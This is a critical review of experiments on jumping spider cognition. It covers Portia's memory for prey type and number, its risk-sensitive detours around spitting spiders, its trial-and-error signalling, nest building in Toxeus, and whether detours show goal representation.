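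A preference for some prey over others does not explain the results. Attacks fell regardless of which of the two prey came first, and spiders in the control groups leapt at the different prey types about equally often. Swapping one lure for another does not explain the results either, because the experimenters also presented a different lure in the orientation trials.

The spiders that leapt took no longer to do so when the prey had changed. This is awkward, because the delay before leaping is the experiment's closest equivalent to a baby's looking time. Cross and Jackson suggest that the top of the ramp was too exposed. A spider that saw unfamiliar prey could stay in the open to work out what it was, or leave, and many left. They predict that spiders with some cover would stay and hesitate. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Gatto, Loukola and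 Agrillo (2021), in *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, report that many of the spiders looked longer at changed prey before approaching it, but the experiment did not find this.

### How much the spider remembers about its prey

It is hard to see how the spider could respond to a change it never saw happen unless it kept something in memory while the shutter was down. Earl counts the result as a demonstration of visual working memory.

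The contents of the memory are less clear. Cross and Jackson conclude that *P. africana* represents the type of prey independently of the way the prey is facing. They rule out a fixed image that the spider compares directly with the new scene, because a turned lure would not match it. They also found no sign that the spider rotates a remembered image until it fits. Recognising prey from any angle would be useful in a web, where the prey may well turn round while the hunter cannot see it.

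A cruder memory would also explain these results. If *Portia* remembered only a lure's colour and rough size, it would notice every change between *Pycnacantha* and *Arachnura* and ignore every rotation, since rotating a lure changes neither. The lures in that pair were 5 and 8 millimetres long, and changes between them produced the two largest effects. The two forms of *Arachnura* were the same size but differed in colour and perhaps in brightness. The two species of *Argyrodes* are a better test of memory for shape, since their lures were equally long, but Cross and Jackson point out that these also differed in surface area and outline and may have differed in their markings.

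They also propose that the memory is partly innate. On this view, a short look at an *Argyrodes* activates a representation that the spider was born with because its ancestors hunted the same prey, rather than teaching the spider what an *Argyrodes* looks like. In support, they cite experiments in which the smell of a prey species made *P. fimbriata* more attentive to the sight of that species, even though the spiders had never seen it before.

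The results of the shutter experiment can be explained without this, because each spider had up to three minutes on the ramp and another 30 seconds at the top to take in a few features of the lure. Testing *Portia* with prey from another continent, or with a painted model of an invented spider, would help to decide between the two accounts. If swapping one invented spider for another also reduced attacks, *Portia* would have to be remembering features it had just learned.

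### One, two and many

Cross and Jackson (2017), in *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator*, combined the same method with a detour. This time the spiders were juveniles, 5 millimetres long. Each started on a tower in a pan of water and could see one to six prey spiders from there. To reach them, it had to set off directly away from them, follow a walkway, climb a second tower with opaque walls and cross a ramp.

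When the spider arrived at the foot of the second tower, the experimenters removed the prey and put back either the same number or a different number. From the top, the spider could see the prey again, and the experimenters recorded whether it crossed the ramp or left by another path. In the Royal Society's *Can spiders really count?* (2017), an interview about the experiment, Cross and Jackson describe the spiders as hesitating when the number had changed. A report by WKMS (2017), a public radio station in Kentucky, says the spiders looked longer. In their review, Cross and colleagues give the measure as whether the spider completed the detour.

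| Numbers compared | Larger number divided by smaller | Did the change reduce completion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 1.3 | No |
| 3 and 6 | 2.0 | No |

The review plots the completion rates in a chart but gives no figures in the text, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the effect. *P. africana* seems to treat one and two as separate numbers and three or more as a single category, "many".

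The spider responded to the change between two and three but not to that between three and six. This fits a memory that can hold only a few separate objects better than it fits the approximate judgement of quantity found in many animals. Gatto and colleagues explain that the accuracy of approximate judgements depends on the ratio between the numbers, so five is easier to tell from ten than from six. A spider with only this ability should have found three and six as easy to tell apart as one and two, and easier than two and three.

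Humans and other primates can quickly recognize very small numbers, an ability called subitizing. Cross and colleagues doubt that *Portia* subitizes, because primates respond within a few seconds and *Portia* normally took a minute or longer. They think it picks out the prey one at a time and holds a separate representation of each.

The spider might not be using number. Gatto and colleagues warn that a larger group usually also has more surface, more outline and less space between its members. Researchers found that one species of ant chose between nests with different numbers of entrances mainly by the total amount of light coming in.

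Cross and Jackson checked whether the spiders were responding to something other than number by changing the size or arrangement of the prey while keeping the number the same. Neither change made a significant difference. The strength of this check depends on how much the size changed, since going from one prey spider to two doubles the amount of prey in view. Going from three to six also doubles the amount, and adds more prey than going from one to two, yet the spiders did not respond to the difference. A spider that compared total amounts would produce that result only if it stopped noticing differences beyond a certain amount.

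The spiders were also less likely to finish the detour when they found more prey than before. If only the final number mattered, spiders put off by a decrease would have been encouraged by an increase, and vice versa. A spider that wanted the largest possible meal, for example, should have been keener to cross the ramp when one prey spider had become two, while one that avoided larger groups because they might be more dangerous should have been keener when two had become one. Attacks in the shutter experiment and crossings in this one became less likely whether the number of prey increased or decreased, so the spiders must have been comparing what they saw with what they had seen earlier.

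Up to 21 minutes passed between the view from the starting tower and the view from the second tower, but the spider may not have had to remember the number of prey for nearly that long. The prey stayed in place until the spider reached the foot of the second tower, and Cross and colleagues describe the scene as going out of view during the climb, so the spider may have seen the prey again from the walkway.

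The same two researchers ran both experiments on the same species, so replication by another laboratory would be valuable. Elizabeth Jakob, who tracks the gaze of *Phidippus*, told Mason that the designs were creative and had inspired her own group's work. Gatto and colleagues accept the findings but caution against comparing them closely with results from bees, because researchers train bees extensively and test spiders without training. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Do spiders count?* (2021) announced that Cross would investigate what numbers mean to jumping spiders.

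### Remembering, expecting and choosing

The name "expectancy violation" suggests more than these experiments can establish. Someone who returns to a parked car and finds that it has changed colour will hesitate even if they were not thinking about the car on the way, because they need only remember the old colour when they see the new one. *Portia* could likewise walk the whole detour with no expectation about the prey, and compare the two scenes only when the second came into view.

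Some experiments on babies and monkeys go further. The experimenter shows the subject an object, hides it behind a screen, and then visibly adds another. A subject that has followed what happened should expect two objects, although it has never seen two together. In both *Portia* experiments, the spider should expect the same scene it saw before, so we can't tell from its behavior whether it expects that scene or only remembers it. Gatto and colleagues go too far in saying that the results suggest a capacity for "spontaneous operations", because the spiders never saw anything added or taken away.

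Experimenters could use Cross and Jackson's shutter for that test. They would hide one lure, let the spider watch a second lure go behind the shutter, and then reveal either one or two. Seeing two should deter a spider that only compares the new scene with the old one, while seeing one should deter a spider that has worked out what ought to be there.

While the shutter was down, the spiders stayed on the ramp and faced the place where the prey had been, which hints that they expected it to reappear. Cross and Jackson discarded any trial in which the spider left, but they discarded no more than 10% of any group's trials for any reason, so at least nine spiders in ten must have waited the full 90 seconds. But jumping spiders often stand still, and *Portia* is slow even for a jumping spider. It would help to know how many spiders stay that long in front of a shutter that never had prey behind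 it.

Planning also requires the spider to use its expectations when choosing what to do. In both experiments, the spider makes the recorded choice after seeing the new scene. It turns away from prey that doesn't match its memory. The spiders on the wrong route in 1997 may have given up for a similar reason, because the view from the first pole didn't match what they remembered. Comparing a scene with memory is a sensible way to check a plan, but a spider could make that comparison without having planned.

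*P. africana* uses number to make at least one choice in its normal life. Small juveniles sometimes gather at the nest of an *Oecobius*, and when one of them catches the *Oecobius*, they share the meal. Gatto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ximena Nelson and Jackson, who found that a juvenile was more likely to settle at a nest with one other *Portia* beside it than at a nest with none, two or three. In the Royal Society interview, Cross and Jackson said they next wanted to find out whether *Portia* can keep track of the numbers of rivals and prey at the same time.

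A juvenile deciding whether to settle can see its rivals as it decides, so it doesn't have to remember how many there are. In the 2016 detour experiment, the spider could likewise choose a walkway while the prey was in view. Experimenters could make the task harder by hiding both boxes before uncovering the walkways. To choose correctly, the spider would then have to remember which box held the prey and work out which path led there.

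## Choosing tactics and solving unfamiliar problems

A hunting *Portia* chooses tactics as well as a route. It can approach a spider from the front or from behind, cross a web immediately or wait, and vary how it plucks the silk. Its tactics often suit the prey so well that they look planned, though a spider can arrive at a suitable tactic without planning.

When a *Portia* goes round a dangerous spider and attacks from the rear, it may be following an inherited rule, triggered by the prey's appearance, that evolved because ancestors that went round left more offspring. It may have started towards the front, provoked a threat and changed course, which would be trial and error. Or it may have chosen the rear before moving because it expected a better outcome there, which would be planning.

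An inherited rule should work the first time, but only in situations like those in which it evolved, and it may differ between populations that live with different prey. Trial and error can solve more unfamiliar problems, but the spider improves only after acting and experiencing the result. A spider that chooses by expected outcome should often solve an unfamiliar problem at the first attempt, as the spiders in the 2016 water experiment did when they picked the right walkway. It should also change its choice when the consequences change, even if the prey looks the same.

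### Going round a spider that spits

*Scytodes pallidus*, a spitting spider, preys mainly on jumping spiders. Spitting spiders squirt sticky gum from their fangs and can immobilise prey up to 10 body lengths away. At Los Baños in the Philippines, *S. pallidus* and *Portia labiata* (now called *P. occidentalis*) regularly eat each other. A female *S. pallidus* carries her eggs in her jaws, where they block the gum, so she has to let go of them before she can spit.

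Jackson, Pollard and colleagues (2002), in *Interpopulation variation in the risk-related decisions of Portia labiata*, first measured how much less dangerous female spitting spiders are when carrying eggs. They put a small, drowsy jumping spider of another species on each female's web. Within 10 minutes, 75% of the 20 eggless females had spat, compared with 3% of the 30 carrying eggs. The researchers then shut each *Portia* in a dish with a spitting spider for 24 hours. Eggless females killed 14 of 60 *Portia*, and egg-carrying females killed none. *Portia* killed 28 of the 60 eggless females and 54 of the 60 with eggs.

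An egg-carrying female is therefore safer and easier to catch. To test whether *Portia* adjusts its approach to this difference, the researchers fixed a leaf to a stand so that its lower end hung 5 centimetres above a table. The spitting spider's web was on the underside of the leaf. *Portia* could leap straight onto the leaf from the table, or walk about 30 centimetres to the base of the stand, climb it and come along the arm from above. Each *Portia* met an eggless female and an egg-carrying female on consecutive days, in random order.

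The researchers tested spiders from Los Baños and from Sagada, a pine-forest area in the mountains where *S. pallidus* does not live.

| Choices over the two tests | Los Baños (27 spiders) | Sagada (22 spiders) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour to the eggless female, leap to the one with eggs | 10 | 5 |
| Leap to the eggless female, detour to the one with eggs | 1 | 4 |
| Detour to both | 14 | 6 |
| Leap to both | 2 | 7 |

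Of the 11 Los Baños spiders that changed their approach, 10 changed it in the direction that fits the risk. The Sagada spiders showed no such pattern, splitting 5 to 4. The published test value for Sagada does not match these counts, but a split this even shows no effect. The Los Baños spiders that switched took a median of 3 minutes to reach the web by leaping, compared with 40 minutes by the detour.

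Even the 14 Los Baños spiders that went round both females seem to have been more careful with the dangerous one, which had no eggs. Their detours took a median of 57 minutes around her, compared with 31 minutes around the female with eggs.

The contrast between the populations is uncertain, because a clear effect in one group and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ. When the switchers are compared directly (10 of 11 against 5 of 9), chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. The populations differ more clearly in their general caution. To reach an eggless female, 24 of the 27 Los Baños spiders made a detour, but only 11 of the 22 Sagada spiders did. Chance would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in a hundred.

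The spiders had little opportunity to learn any of this. Jackson and colleagues used spiders from the second and third laboratory-reared generations, and neither they nor their parents had met a spitting spider before the experiment. Half of the choices came a day after a first encounter, from which the spider could have learned something, but the random order should have spread that effect over both kinds of female.

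Natural selection at Los Baños probably made *Portia* tend to detour when it sees a spitting spider, but less so when the spider is a female carrying eggs. This explains the detours better than the idea that *Portia* works out the danger by looking. To do that, it would need to know that this prey spits, that the gum comes from the jaws, and that eggs get in the way, and nothing it can see from the table shows the first two. A *Portia* clever enough to infer them should also be able to do so if its family comes from Sagada, since it sees the same scene.

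Such a rule determines only which kind of approach the spider prefers. The spider still has to find a way around, and in this case it had to notice that a stand some distance away led to the leaf. An inherited preference for attacking from behind could combine with the kind of route-finding that the walkway experiments tested.

It is also unclear what the Los Baños spiders respond to. They may notice that something is blocking the female's jaws, or only that she is carrying a large pale bundle. The bundle might even attract hungry spiders as extra food, regardless of whether the approach is safer. An experimenter could test this by gluing an egg sac to the back of a dead spitting spider and using it as a lure. A *Portia* that leapt straight at it would be responding to the eggs themselves, since they would not be blocking the jaws.

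Three Los Baños spiders leapt at eggless females, which seems reckless. Jackson and colleagues speculate that such errors may be evidence of a mind, since people expect automatic behaviour to be reliable. I would give that idea little weight.

 An inherited rule can be unreliable too, especially if the spider has to recognise the eggs from a distance and sometimes misses them.

### Moving while the web shakes

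A spider can feel the vibrations of an intruder walking on its web. Wilcox, Jackson and Gentile (1996), in *Spiderweb smokescreens*, found that *Portia* gets round this by moving when something else is shaking the web. They disturbed webs, mainly with wind and a magnet, and watched *P. fimbriata*, *P. labiata*, *P. schultzi* and *P. africana*. All four species moved significantly further and attacked more often during disturbances than between them. The shaking seems to help partly by making it harder for the prey to sense *Portia*'s steps.

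*Portia* used the tactic only against spiders, not when the web held a live insect, a wrapped insect or an egg sac, none of which would attack an intruder. This suggests that it was not moving simply because the web shook, as any jumping spider might. It could also locate the prey when the disturbance came from elsewhere, so it was not just walking towards the vibration.

*Portia* could do all of this by following a rule to advance whenever there is a spider in the web and the web is shaking, without expecting the shaking to hide its steps. An assassin bug that raids webs has independently evolved the same tactic, which suggests that natural selection can produce it fairly easily. *Portia* would look more like a planner if it stopped using the tactic after finding that a particular spider detected its approach despite the shaking.

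*Portia* also exploits distractions that its prey creates. According to *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, *P. fimbriata* waits until the web-builder *Zosis genicularis* is busy wrapping an insect, then crosses the web to attack. The paper uses this hunt to argue that researchers should not automatically start from the simplest explanation. *Portia* belongs to a family with a relatively large upper brain for a spider, and it hunts varied and scattered prey, so complex cognition is a reasonable starting hypothesis. That seems fair as advice on where to start, but the same facts would also lead one to expect many inherited rules, and waiting until the prey is busy is consistent with such a rule.

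### Plucking until something works

Inherited rules are less convincing as a full explanation of aggressive mimicry, in which *Portia* deceives prey with signals, such as by plucking a web like a trapped insect. It can make these signals with any of its eight legs and two palps, the short limbs beside its mouth. Even if each limb could only move or stay still, there would be 1,023 combinations with at least one limb moving. Each limb can also move in different ways, so *Portia* can't try every combination on each spider it meets.

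*Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* (Jackson and Wilcox, 1993) used observation and experiment to show that *Portia* finds suitable signals by trial and error. *Portia* begins with a variety of signals, repeats those that bring an appropriate response from the resident spider, and tries something else when a signal fails. *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* (Jackson and Nelson, 2011) added *P. africana* to the three species already known to use trial and error in this way.

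The process needs very little memory. The spider has to remember the signal it has just made and notice whether the prey's next move was useful, but it does not have to predict how the prey will respond. The spider presumably inherits its criteria for a useful response, since one that treated a charging opponent as a success would be unlikely to survive long.

Inheritance also seems to affect which signals the spider tries. In an earlier study of spitting spiders, Jackson and others found that *P. labiata* from Los Baños plucked the web softly with its palps before detouring and leaping. These faint signals make the spitting spider wander, which keeps it in the open. The Los Baños spiders avoided stronger signals that might provoke a full attack, but spiders from Sagada did not. None of the spiders had met this prey before. A *Portia* that faces a spitting spider may therefore start with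 a safe, inherited set of signals and fine-tune them by trial and error.

### Leaping or swimming off an island

*Portia* might use trial and error only to find signals that work on webs. To test this, Jackson, Carter and Tarsitano gave *P. fimbriata* a problem in 2001 that it is unlikely to meet in nature. Cross and colleagues describe the method in their review.

The spider emerged from a hole in a small island in a tray of water. A ring of dry land, the atoll, surrounded the island, and more water separated the atoll from the edge of the tray. The spider could leave the island by leaping, which took it about halfway across before it had to swim, or by lowering itself onto the water and swimming the whole way.

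Before each trial, the experimenters decided at random which method would succeed. If the spider used that method, they made waves behind it with a small plastic scoop to help it across to the atoll. If it used the other, they made waves that pushed it back to the island. Spiders that reached the atoll usually used the same method again to get to the edge of the tray, while those pushed back to the island usually switched methods on their next attempt.

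Because success and failure were assigned at random, a difference between the groups has to come from what happened after the first choice. A spider with a fixed preference for leaping would often repeat itself, but equally often after success and after failure. If every spider leapt 70% of the time regardless of what had happened, then in each group 49% would leap twice and 9% would swim twice, so 58% would repeat their first method.

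That could still be a very simple effect. The rule "do the same again unless something pushes you back" would be enough to produce it, and a sudden wave in the face may be alarming enough to make a spider change what it is doing. The rule requires a trace of the last action and its result, but no understanding of the tray. The spider also learns whether a method works by trying it in the water, whereas a planner would have to choose the right method before entering. Foresight could not have helped here, because the spider had no way to find out from the island which method would work.

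### Which spiders solve the island problem

Jackson, Cross and Carter (2006), in *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem*, gave the island problem to *P. labiata* from the two Philippine populations. Los Baños spiders solved it significantly more often than Sagada spiders, both by repeating a method that had worked and by dropping one that had not. The researchers then made the first choice always fail and gave the spiders repeated chances to respond. The Sagada spiders still made little use of trial and error, so their lower success was not simply due to having too few chances.

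Earlier work had found that Los Baños spiders also relied more on trial and error than Sagada spiders when making web signals. Cross and colleagues connect this with the wider range of prey spiders in the lowland rainforest at Los Baños. A hunter that meets many kinds of prey gains more from adjusting its signals as it goes.

This pattern makes the spitting-spider result harder to interpret. If Los Baños spiders do better in every task, they may be generally more flexible or more at ease in a laboratory, and the difference in their detours may not reflect a special rule about *S. pallidus*. But general flexibility would not explain how a spider that has never met *S. pallidus* could recognize that an eggless female is the dangerous one, so an inherited response to that prey still seems necessary. Testing both populations with a dangerous spider found only at Sagada would help. If inherited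 rules fit the local prey, the Sagada spiders should handle it better.

In 2015, Cross and Jackson compared nine species from *Portia*'s subfamily in the island test. Seven of them (two species of *Portia*, two of *Brettus* and three of *Cyrba*) use aggressive mimicry and find their signals by trial and error. All seven tended to repeat a successful method and switch after a failure. Cross and Jackson found no evidence that the other two, *Cocalus gibbosus* and *Paracyrba wanlessi*, solved the problem.

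*Cocalus* is the more informative of those two because it also invades webs and prefers spiders as prey, and lacks only *Portia*'s aggressive mimicry. Hunting dangerous prey in webs is therefore not enough to make a spider good at the island problem. This supports Cross and Jackson's view that the skill is a by-product of adjusting signals. *Paracyrba* specialises in mosquitoes, so its failure fits several explanations.

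The comparison includes only two species without aggressive mimicry. If two of the nine species failed for unrelated reasons, the chance that they would be exactly those two is one in 36. Related species also tend to behave alike, and the nine belong to only five genera. Counting each genus once raises that chance to one in 10. The two species might also have failed because they mind the water less or react differently to waves. Even so, the results support the same conclusion as the comparison between Los Baños and Sagada, which involved a single species and so avoids most of these problems.

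Cross and colleagues see the island results as a step from skills tied to one kind of problem towards more general ones. The results show *Portia* using trial and error on a problem other than catching prey, but they don't show planning. Cross and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scheme of four kinds of creature, which distinguishes animals that learn by trying things out from those that test their options internally.

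### Building a nest where there are no corners

The strongest recent claim of planning in a jumping spider comes from a study of nest building, *Creative problem solving in a jumping spider* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested females of the ant-mimicking *Toxeus maxillosus* under four difficult laboratory conditions and report exploration, flexibility, insight and planning of actions. In one condition, a dome without corners, the spiders first stretched a flat layer of silk across part of the dome and then built between that layer and the curved ceiling, a method the researchers had not seen before.

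According to Mason, the researchers interpreted the spiders' long delay before building as "prospective planning prior to an insight-like resolution". Once the spiders began building, they worked for an average of 30 hours, three times as long as in a square box.

Jiang (2026), in the dataset for *Creative problem solving in a jumping spider*, defines the delay as all the time between entering the apparatus and starting to build, including any rest. The researchers put the spiders in the apparatus between 10 and 11 in the morning. The average delay of nearly 19 hours therefore lasted until about five or six the next morning, and some of what looks like planning may be sleep. The dataset also has a separate entry for time spent sleeping, grooming or eating after building began, so building may not have been as continuous as Mason's account suggests.

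The spiders may not have been new to the task either. The dataset lists a tube as a control, followed by challenges with a corner, leaves and the dome, and the researchers moved spiders to a new condition once they had finished a recognisable nest. If the spiders met the conditions in that order, many would have already built several nests before they reached the dome. They would have had practice, but might also have needed longer to replenish their silk, which would lengthen the delay without any planning. These possibilities make the waiting time hard to interpret, even though the earlier nests were not training in how to build in a dome.

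In the other main test, a piece of sponge hung on a string inside the dome. Of 33 spiders, 2 built no nest, 15 built one without the sponge, and 16 used the sponge. Some of the 16 attached silk to it, raised it 1.5 centimetres (more than twice their own length) to half a centimetre below the ceiling, and built in the gap. Others fixed it upright against the ceiling to make a corner, pulled it level to make a floor, or rolled it partway into a cylinder and closed it with silk.

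Wang and colleagues compare this with string-pulling, a standard test in which an animal must pull up food hanging on a string. *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, a study of New Caledonian crows, explains that researchers proposed insight because crows and parrots often succeed within seconds of first seeing the problem. It describes insight as a kind of "mental scenario building", in which an animal can favour or reject actions based on their probable outcomes before experiencing them. Earlier studies of several small songbirds had pointed to trial and error instead.

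Speed matters to that argument because a fast solution leaves little time for trial and error, but the spiders had days. A spider could attach a line to the sponge, tighten it, feel the sponge come closer to the ceiling and continue, improving the site a little with each pull. It would need to recognise a good nest site, as these spiders evidently do, but not to foresee the finished structure.

Pulling on silk is also ordinary behaviour for at least some spiders. *How Did the Spider Cross the River?* describes *Caerostris darwini*, an orb-weaver from another family, which lets silk drift across a river and, once the silk catches on something, reels it in to tighten it. All 19 spiders observed at this stage did so. If *Toxeus* likewise tightens the lines it attaches while building, it could lift a light, loosely hanging sponge without intending to.

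Practice with nest material may help other animals in the same way. *How far will a behaviourally flexible invasive bird go to innovate?* notes that most birds and bumblebees build nests, which involves pulling and handling strands. It reports spontaneous string-pulling in all 9 blue tits tested, 3 of 4 New Caledonian crows, 1 of 12 great tits and 2 bumblebees. Success at string-pulling therefore does not reliably indicate one particular kind of thinking.

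The variety of the spiders' solutions is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues see it as flexible, goal-directed manipulation, and a single fixed sequence of movements would be unlikely to produce a gap, a corner, a floor and a cylinder. But a process of pulling, fastening and checking would also produce different structures depending on where the first lines happened to go. Video of the early stages could distinguish between these explanations. A spider with a plan should attach its first lines where the final structure needs them and make few false starts, while one without a plan would often detach lines or abandon a half-raised sponge. Another test would be to hang a sponge in a box that already has good corners. If the spiders raised it just as often there, they would not be doing it to make up for a missing corner.

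Wang and colleagues suggest that prolonged maternal care may have driven the evolution of such abilities, since *T. maxillosus* mothers tend their young in the nest for weeks, as many inventive birds and mammals do. Their experiments can't test that idea because they involved only this one species. Testing it would require a comparison like the one on the island, using the same dome for related spiders that do and do not care for their young.

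## Whether the detours show that the spider represents a goal

A goal representation is a representation of an outcome that helps an animal select actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. If a *Portia* on a tower represents reaching the prey as a goal, it takes a particular walkway partly because it expects the walkway to lead to the prey. A spider could also complete a detour without representing a goal, if each step simply triggered the next.

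Cross and colleagues argue for something close to this in their 2020 review. In outline, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The spider chooses the correct path when the prey is out of sight.
2. Its choice depends on what it saw at the end of the path.
3. Neither a fixed response nor past reward explains the choice.
4. The spider therefore represents the prey as a goal and the path as a means of reaching it.

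Cross and Jackson conclude, more loosely, that *Portia* relies on an internal representation of the problem when it forms a plan and carries it out. For the prey to count as a goal, that representation would have to include the prey as the expected result of taking the path.

### Dennett's four creatures

Cross and colleagues reach their conclusion by elimination, using Dennett's four kinds of creature. A Darwinian creature acts on solutions built in by natural selection. A Skinnerian creature (after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner) tries things out and repeats whatever worked. A Popperian creature (after the philosopher Karl Popper) tests possible actions internally before performing one, so it can reject a bad action without being harmed by it. A Gregorian creature (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) also thinks with tools such as language and written numbers. Cross and colleagues expect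 the boundaries between these kinds to blur in real animals.

They argue that *Portia* did not solve the two-walkway problem as a Skinnerian creature, because none of the spiders had experienced the result of taking either path. They also rule out a Darwinian creature, because the experimenters picked the correct path at random before each trial, so the spiders could not have inherited the answer. They are left with the explanation that *Portia* solved the problem as a Popperian creature.

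However, the spiders could have inherited a method of finding the answer. A pocket calculator gives the right answer to sums that nobody has entered before because it applies a fixed procedure to whatever numbers it receives. A spider that traces surfaces with its eyes from the prey to the ground would likewise get a different answer from each scene. Cross and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish having a solution from having the capacity to find one, and they call the capacity innate. But an inherited capacity could work with or without the spider testing actions internally, and placing the prey at random does not show which.

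A spider that traces paths with its eyes falls between Dennett's types. It separates good routes from bad ones before taking a step, which is the main benefit of being a Popperian creature. But it does so by looking at the real routes, so it needs no inner model to test them in. Cross and Jackson take part of their scheme from Hector Geffner, a planning researcher who describes the Popperian way of choosing actions as "model-based". Cross and Jackson prefer the term "representation". This standard is easier to meet because a spider can represent a single destination without modelling what would happen on each path.

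### What the spider has to remember

There is strong evidence that *Portia* and its relatives choose correctly when the prey is out of sight. The strongest is that spiders made 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones after the experimenters had emptied the boxes. But each spider made only one choice. Bennett (1990) argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires requires studying an animal's responses to whole classes of sensory input, because a single performance cannot be interpreted.

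Random placement of the prey partly answers this objection. Suppose that 94% of spiders choose correctly when the prey is on the left, and 94% when it is on the right. At most 6% would fail on each side, so at least 88% would choose correctly whichever side the prey was on. The typical spider therefore had a flexible response, even though the experimenters saw it respond to prey on only one side. The range of inputs is still narrow, since every spider in the water experiment saw two boxes, two walkways and the same kind of prey.

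It is less certain what the spider remembers. Cross, in *Comparative Cognition* (2024), infers from the detour experiments that *Portia* had to hold a representation of the hidden prey in working memory. But she and her colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that the spider's main decision was to reach the start of the correct path, and a spider can do that without remembering the prey.

Cross and Jackson take their standard of representation partly from the philosopher Tyler Burge. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that perception begins to represent the world when an animal can pick out a stable feature, such as an object's size or distance, even though the pattern of light reaching its eyes changes. Jumping spiders probably meet this standard. *P. africana* treated a lure as the same prey after the experimenters turned it round, and *Phidippus* registered how far away a fly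 was.

But Burge's standard concerns what an animal perceives, and an animal can perceive something without having it as a goal. A spider might represent the prey, the rods and the ground as stable objects and still pick its path by a procedure that never uses the prey as an expected result. Meeting Burge's standard is therefore better evidence that the spider has representations than that it represents a goal.

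### The prey as a cause and the prey as an outcome

What the spider sees at the end of the path clearly affects its choice. In the causeway experiment, no spider that had seen leaves took the walkway. But this doesn't show that the spiders that did take it expected prey at the far end and took it for that reason. Tarsitano and Andrew's scanning rules start from the prey, so they would produce the same result in a spider that couldn't expect anything.

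The preference for blood-carrying mosquitoes that Cross and Jackson found in *Evarcha* is harder to explain this way, because there was prey on both poles. One natural interpretation is that the spider compares the two outcomes and picks the better one.

*Planning, Memory, and Decision Making* (2011), however, describes a way for an animal to show a preference without comparing options. In the sequential choice model it discusses, each option has its own typical delay before the animal responds, and better options have shorter delays. When the animal meets two options together, each delay runs as it would if that option were alone, and the animal takes whichever option it responds to first.

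A made-up example shows how strong the resulting preference can be. Suppose a spider that sees only the mosquito sets off after 2, 4 or 6 minutes, with equal probability, and one that sees only the other prey sets off after 5, 7 or 9. With both in view, there are nine equally likely pairs of delays. The mosquito's delay is shorter in eight of them, all except 6 and 5, so the spider would go to the mosquito 89% of the time.

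Experimenters could test whether *Evarcha* works like this by timing how long spiders stay on the platform in trials with one lure and in trials with two. In the example, a spider with both prey in view would set off after 3.9 minutes on average, slightly sooner than the 4 minutes for the mosquito alone. A spider that weighed one prey against the other would probably take longer when it saw both.

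### Earlier experience and inherited routines

Past reward cannot have taught the spiders which path to take, because they were new to the apparatus. But they had lived in cages and caught live spiders there. A young *Portia* could have learned from this that walking along an unbroken surface usually gets it to the other end, and then applied this to a glass walkway. This objection only slightly weakens the argument, because an animal that learned something so general, and could use it to choose a path from a lookout, would already be doing much of what the argument is meant to show.

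Inherited routines are a more serious possibility. Eberhard, Höbel and colleagues (2021), in *Insightful behaviour in arthropods?*, describe two arthropods that solved rare and perhaps completely new problems. One explanation they consider is that natural selection shaped a routine for another purpose and that the animal is built to use it in the new situation too. A glass walkway may be new to *Portia*, but it poses much the same problem as a branch, so a habit of tracing branches with the eyes would work on both.

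In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson give a general reason why such cases are hard to judge. Evolution makes behaviour look rational in the situations for which it evolved, whether or not the individual animal reasons, so an observer can tell the difference only where actions stop having their usual results. Heyes and Dickinson apply this to search images, a predator's readiness to notice one kind of prey, and to the "cognitive maps" that some researchers attribute to bees. In their view, neither counts as a belief unless the animal acts on it in a way that makes sense given its content.

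In the detour experiments on *Portia* so far, an unbroken walkway has always led to the box it appeared to lead to, even if the box was empty by the time the spider reached it. The experiments therefore rule out inherited responses such as "turn left" or "take the nearest path", but not an inherited way of tracing paths.

### Four mechanisms that could produce a detour

The spider could produce its detours in at least four ways, which differ in how much it has to carry away from the lookout.

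| Mechanism | What the spider remembers | Findings it predicts | Findings it does not predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach along whatever surface looks continuous | Nothing | More spiders take the walkway when the causeway is missing | Correct choice between two unbroken walkways after the prey has gone; correct choices on reversed routes; no use of the walkway after seeing leaves |
| Remember only the start of the chosen path | One place | Correct choices with the prey hidden or removed; walking past the wrong walkway | Giving up early on the wrong route; turning away when the type or number of prey has changed |
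| Hold the prey's position and pick secondary objectives | The prey's direction and distance | *Phidippus* turns to face a missing fly; spiders may give up where a rod leads away from the prey | Choosing a path that starts on the far side from the prey, unless the spider has already seen that the two connect; effects of prey type and number |
| Compare represented routes by their outcomes | Each route and what lies at its end | Correct choices with the prey removed; *Evarcha* goes to the preferred prey; spiders notice that the prey has changed | *Trite* shows no clear preference for tracks with flies; most *Portia* that need the walkway fail to finish it |

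Following continuous surfaces might help a spider move along a path once it has started, but it cannot explain how the spider chooses between two unbroken walkways.

*Portia* could make all of its correct choices by remembering only the start of the path, provided it can identify the right start from its lookout point. Tarsitano and Andrew's scanning rules offer one way to do this. The rules do not explain the experiments in which *P. africana* turned away from prey that had changed, so the spider must also remember something about the prey. However, the two memories may be unconnected. The spider could use one to decide where to walk and the other to check the prey when it comes back into view. If the spider represented a goal, the memories would be connected, since it would walk to the start of the path because it expected to reach that prey.

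Remembering the prey's position would be most useful in the forest. Cross and colleagues note that natural detours often have several branches, so the spider has to choose a direction repeatedly, and that nobody has reproduced this with *Portia*. They turn instead to Hill's experiments on *Phidippus*. A spider that uses the prey's remembered position to choose its next move comes close to having a goal representation. But a ship's autopilot also stores a port's position and steers toward it. Using a stored position to choose a direction does not require expecting any particular outcome on arrival, or having a reason to want it.

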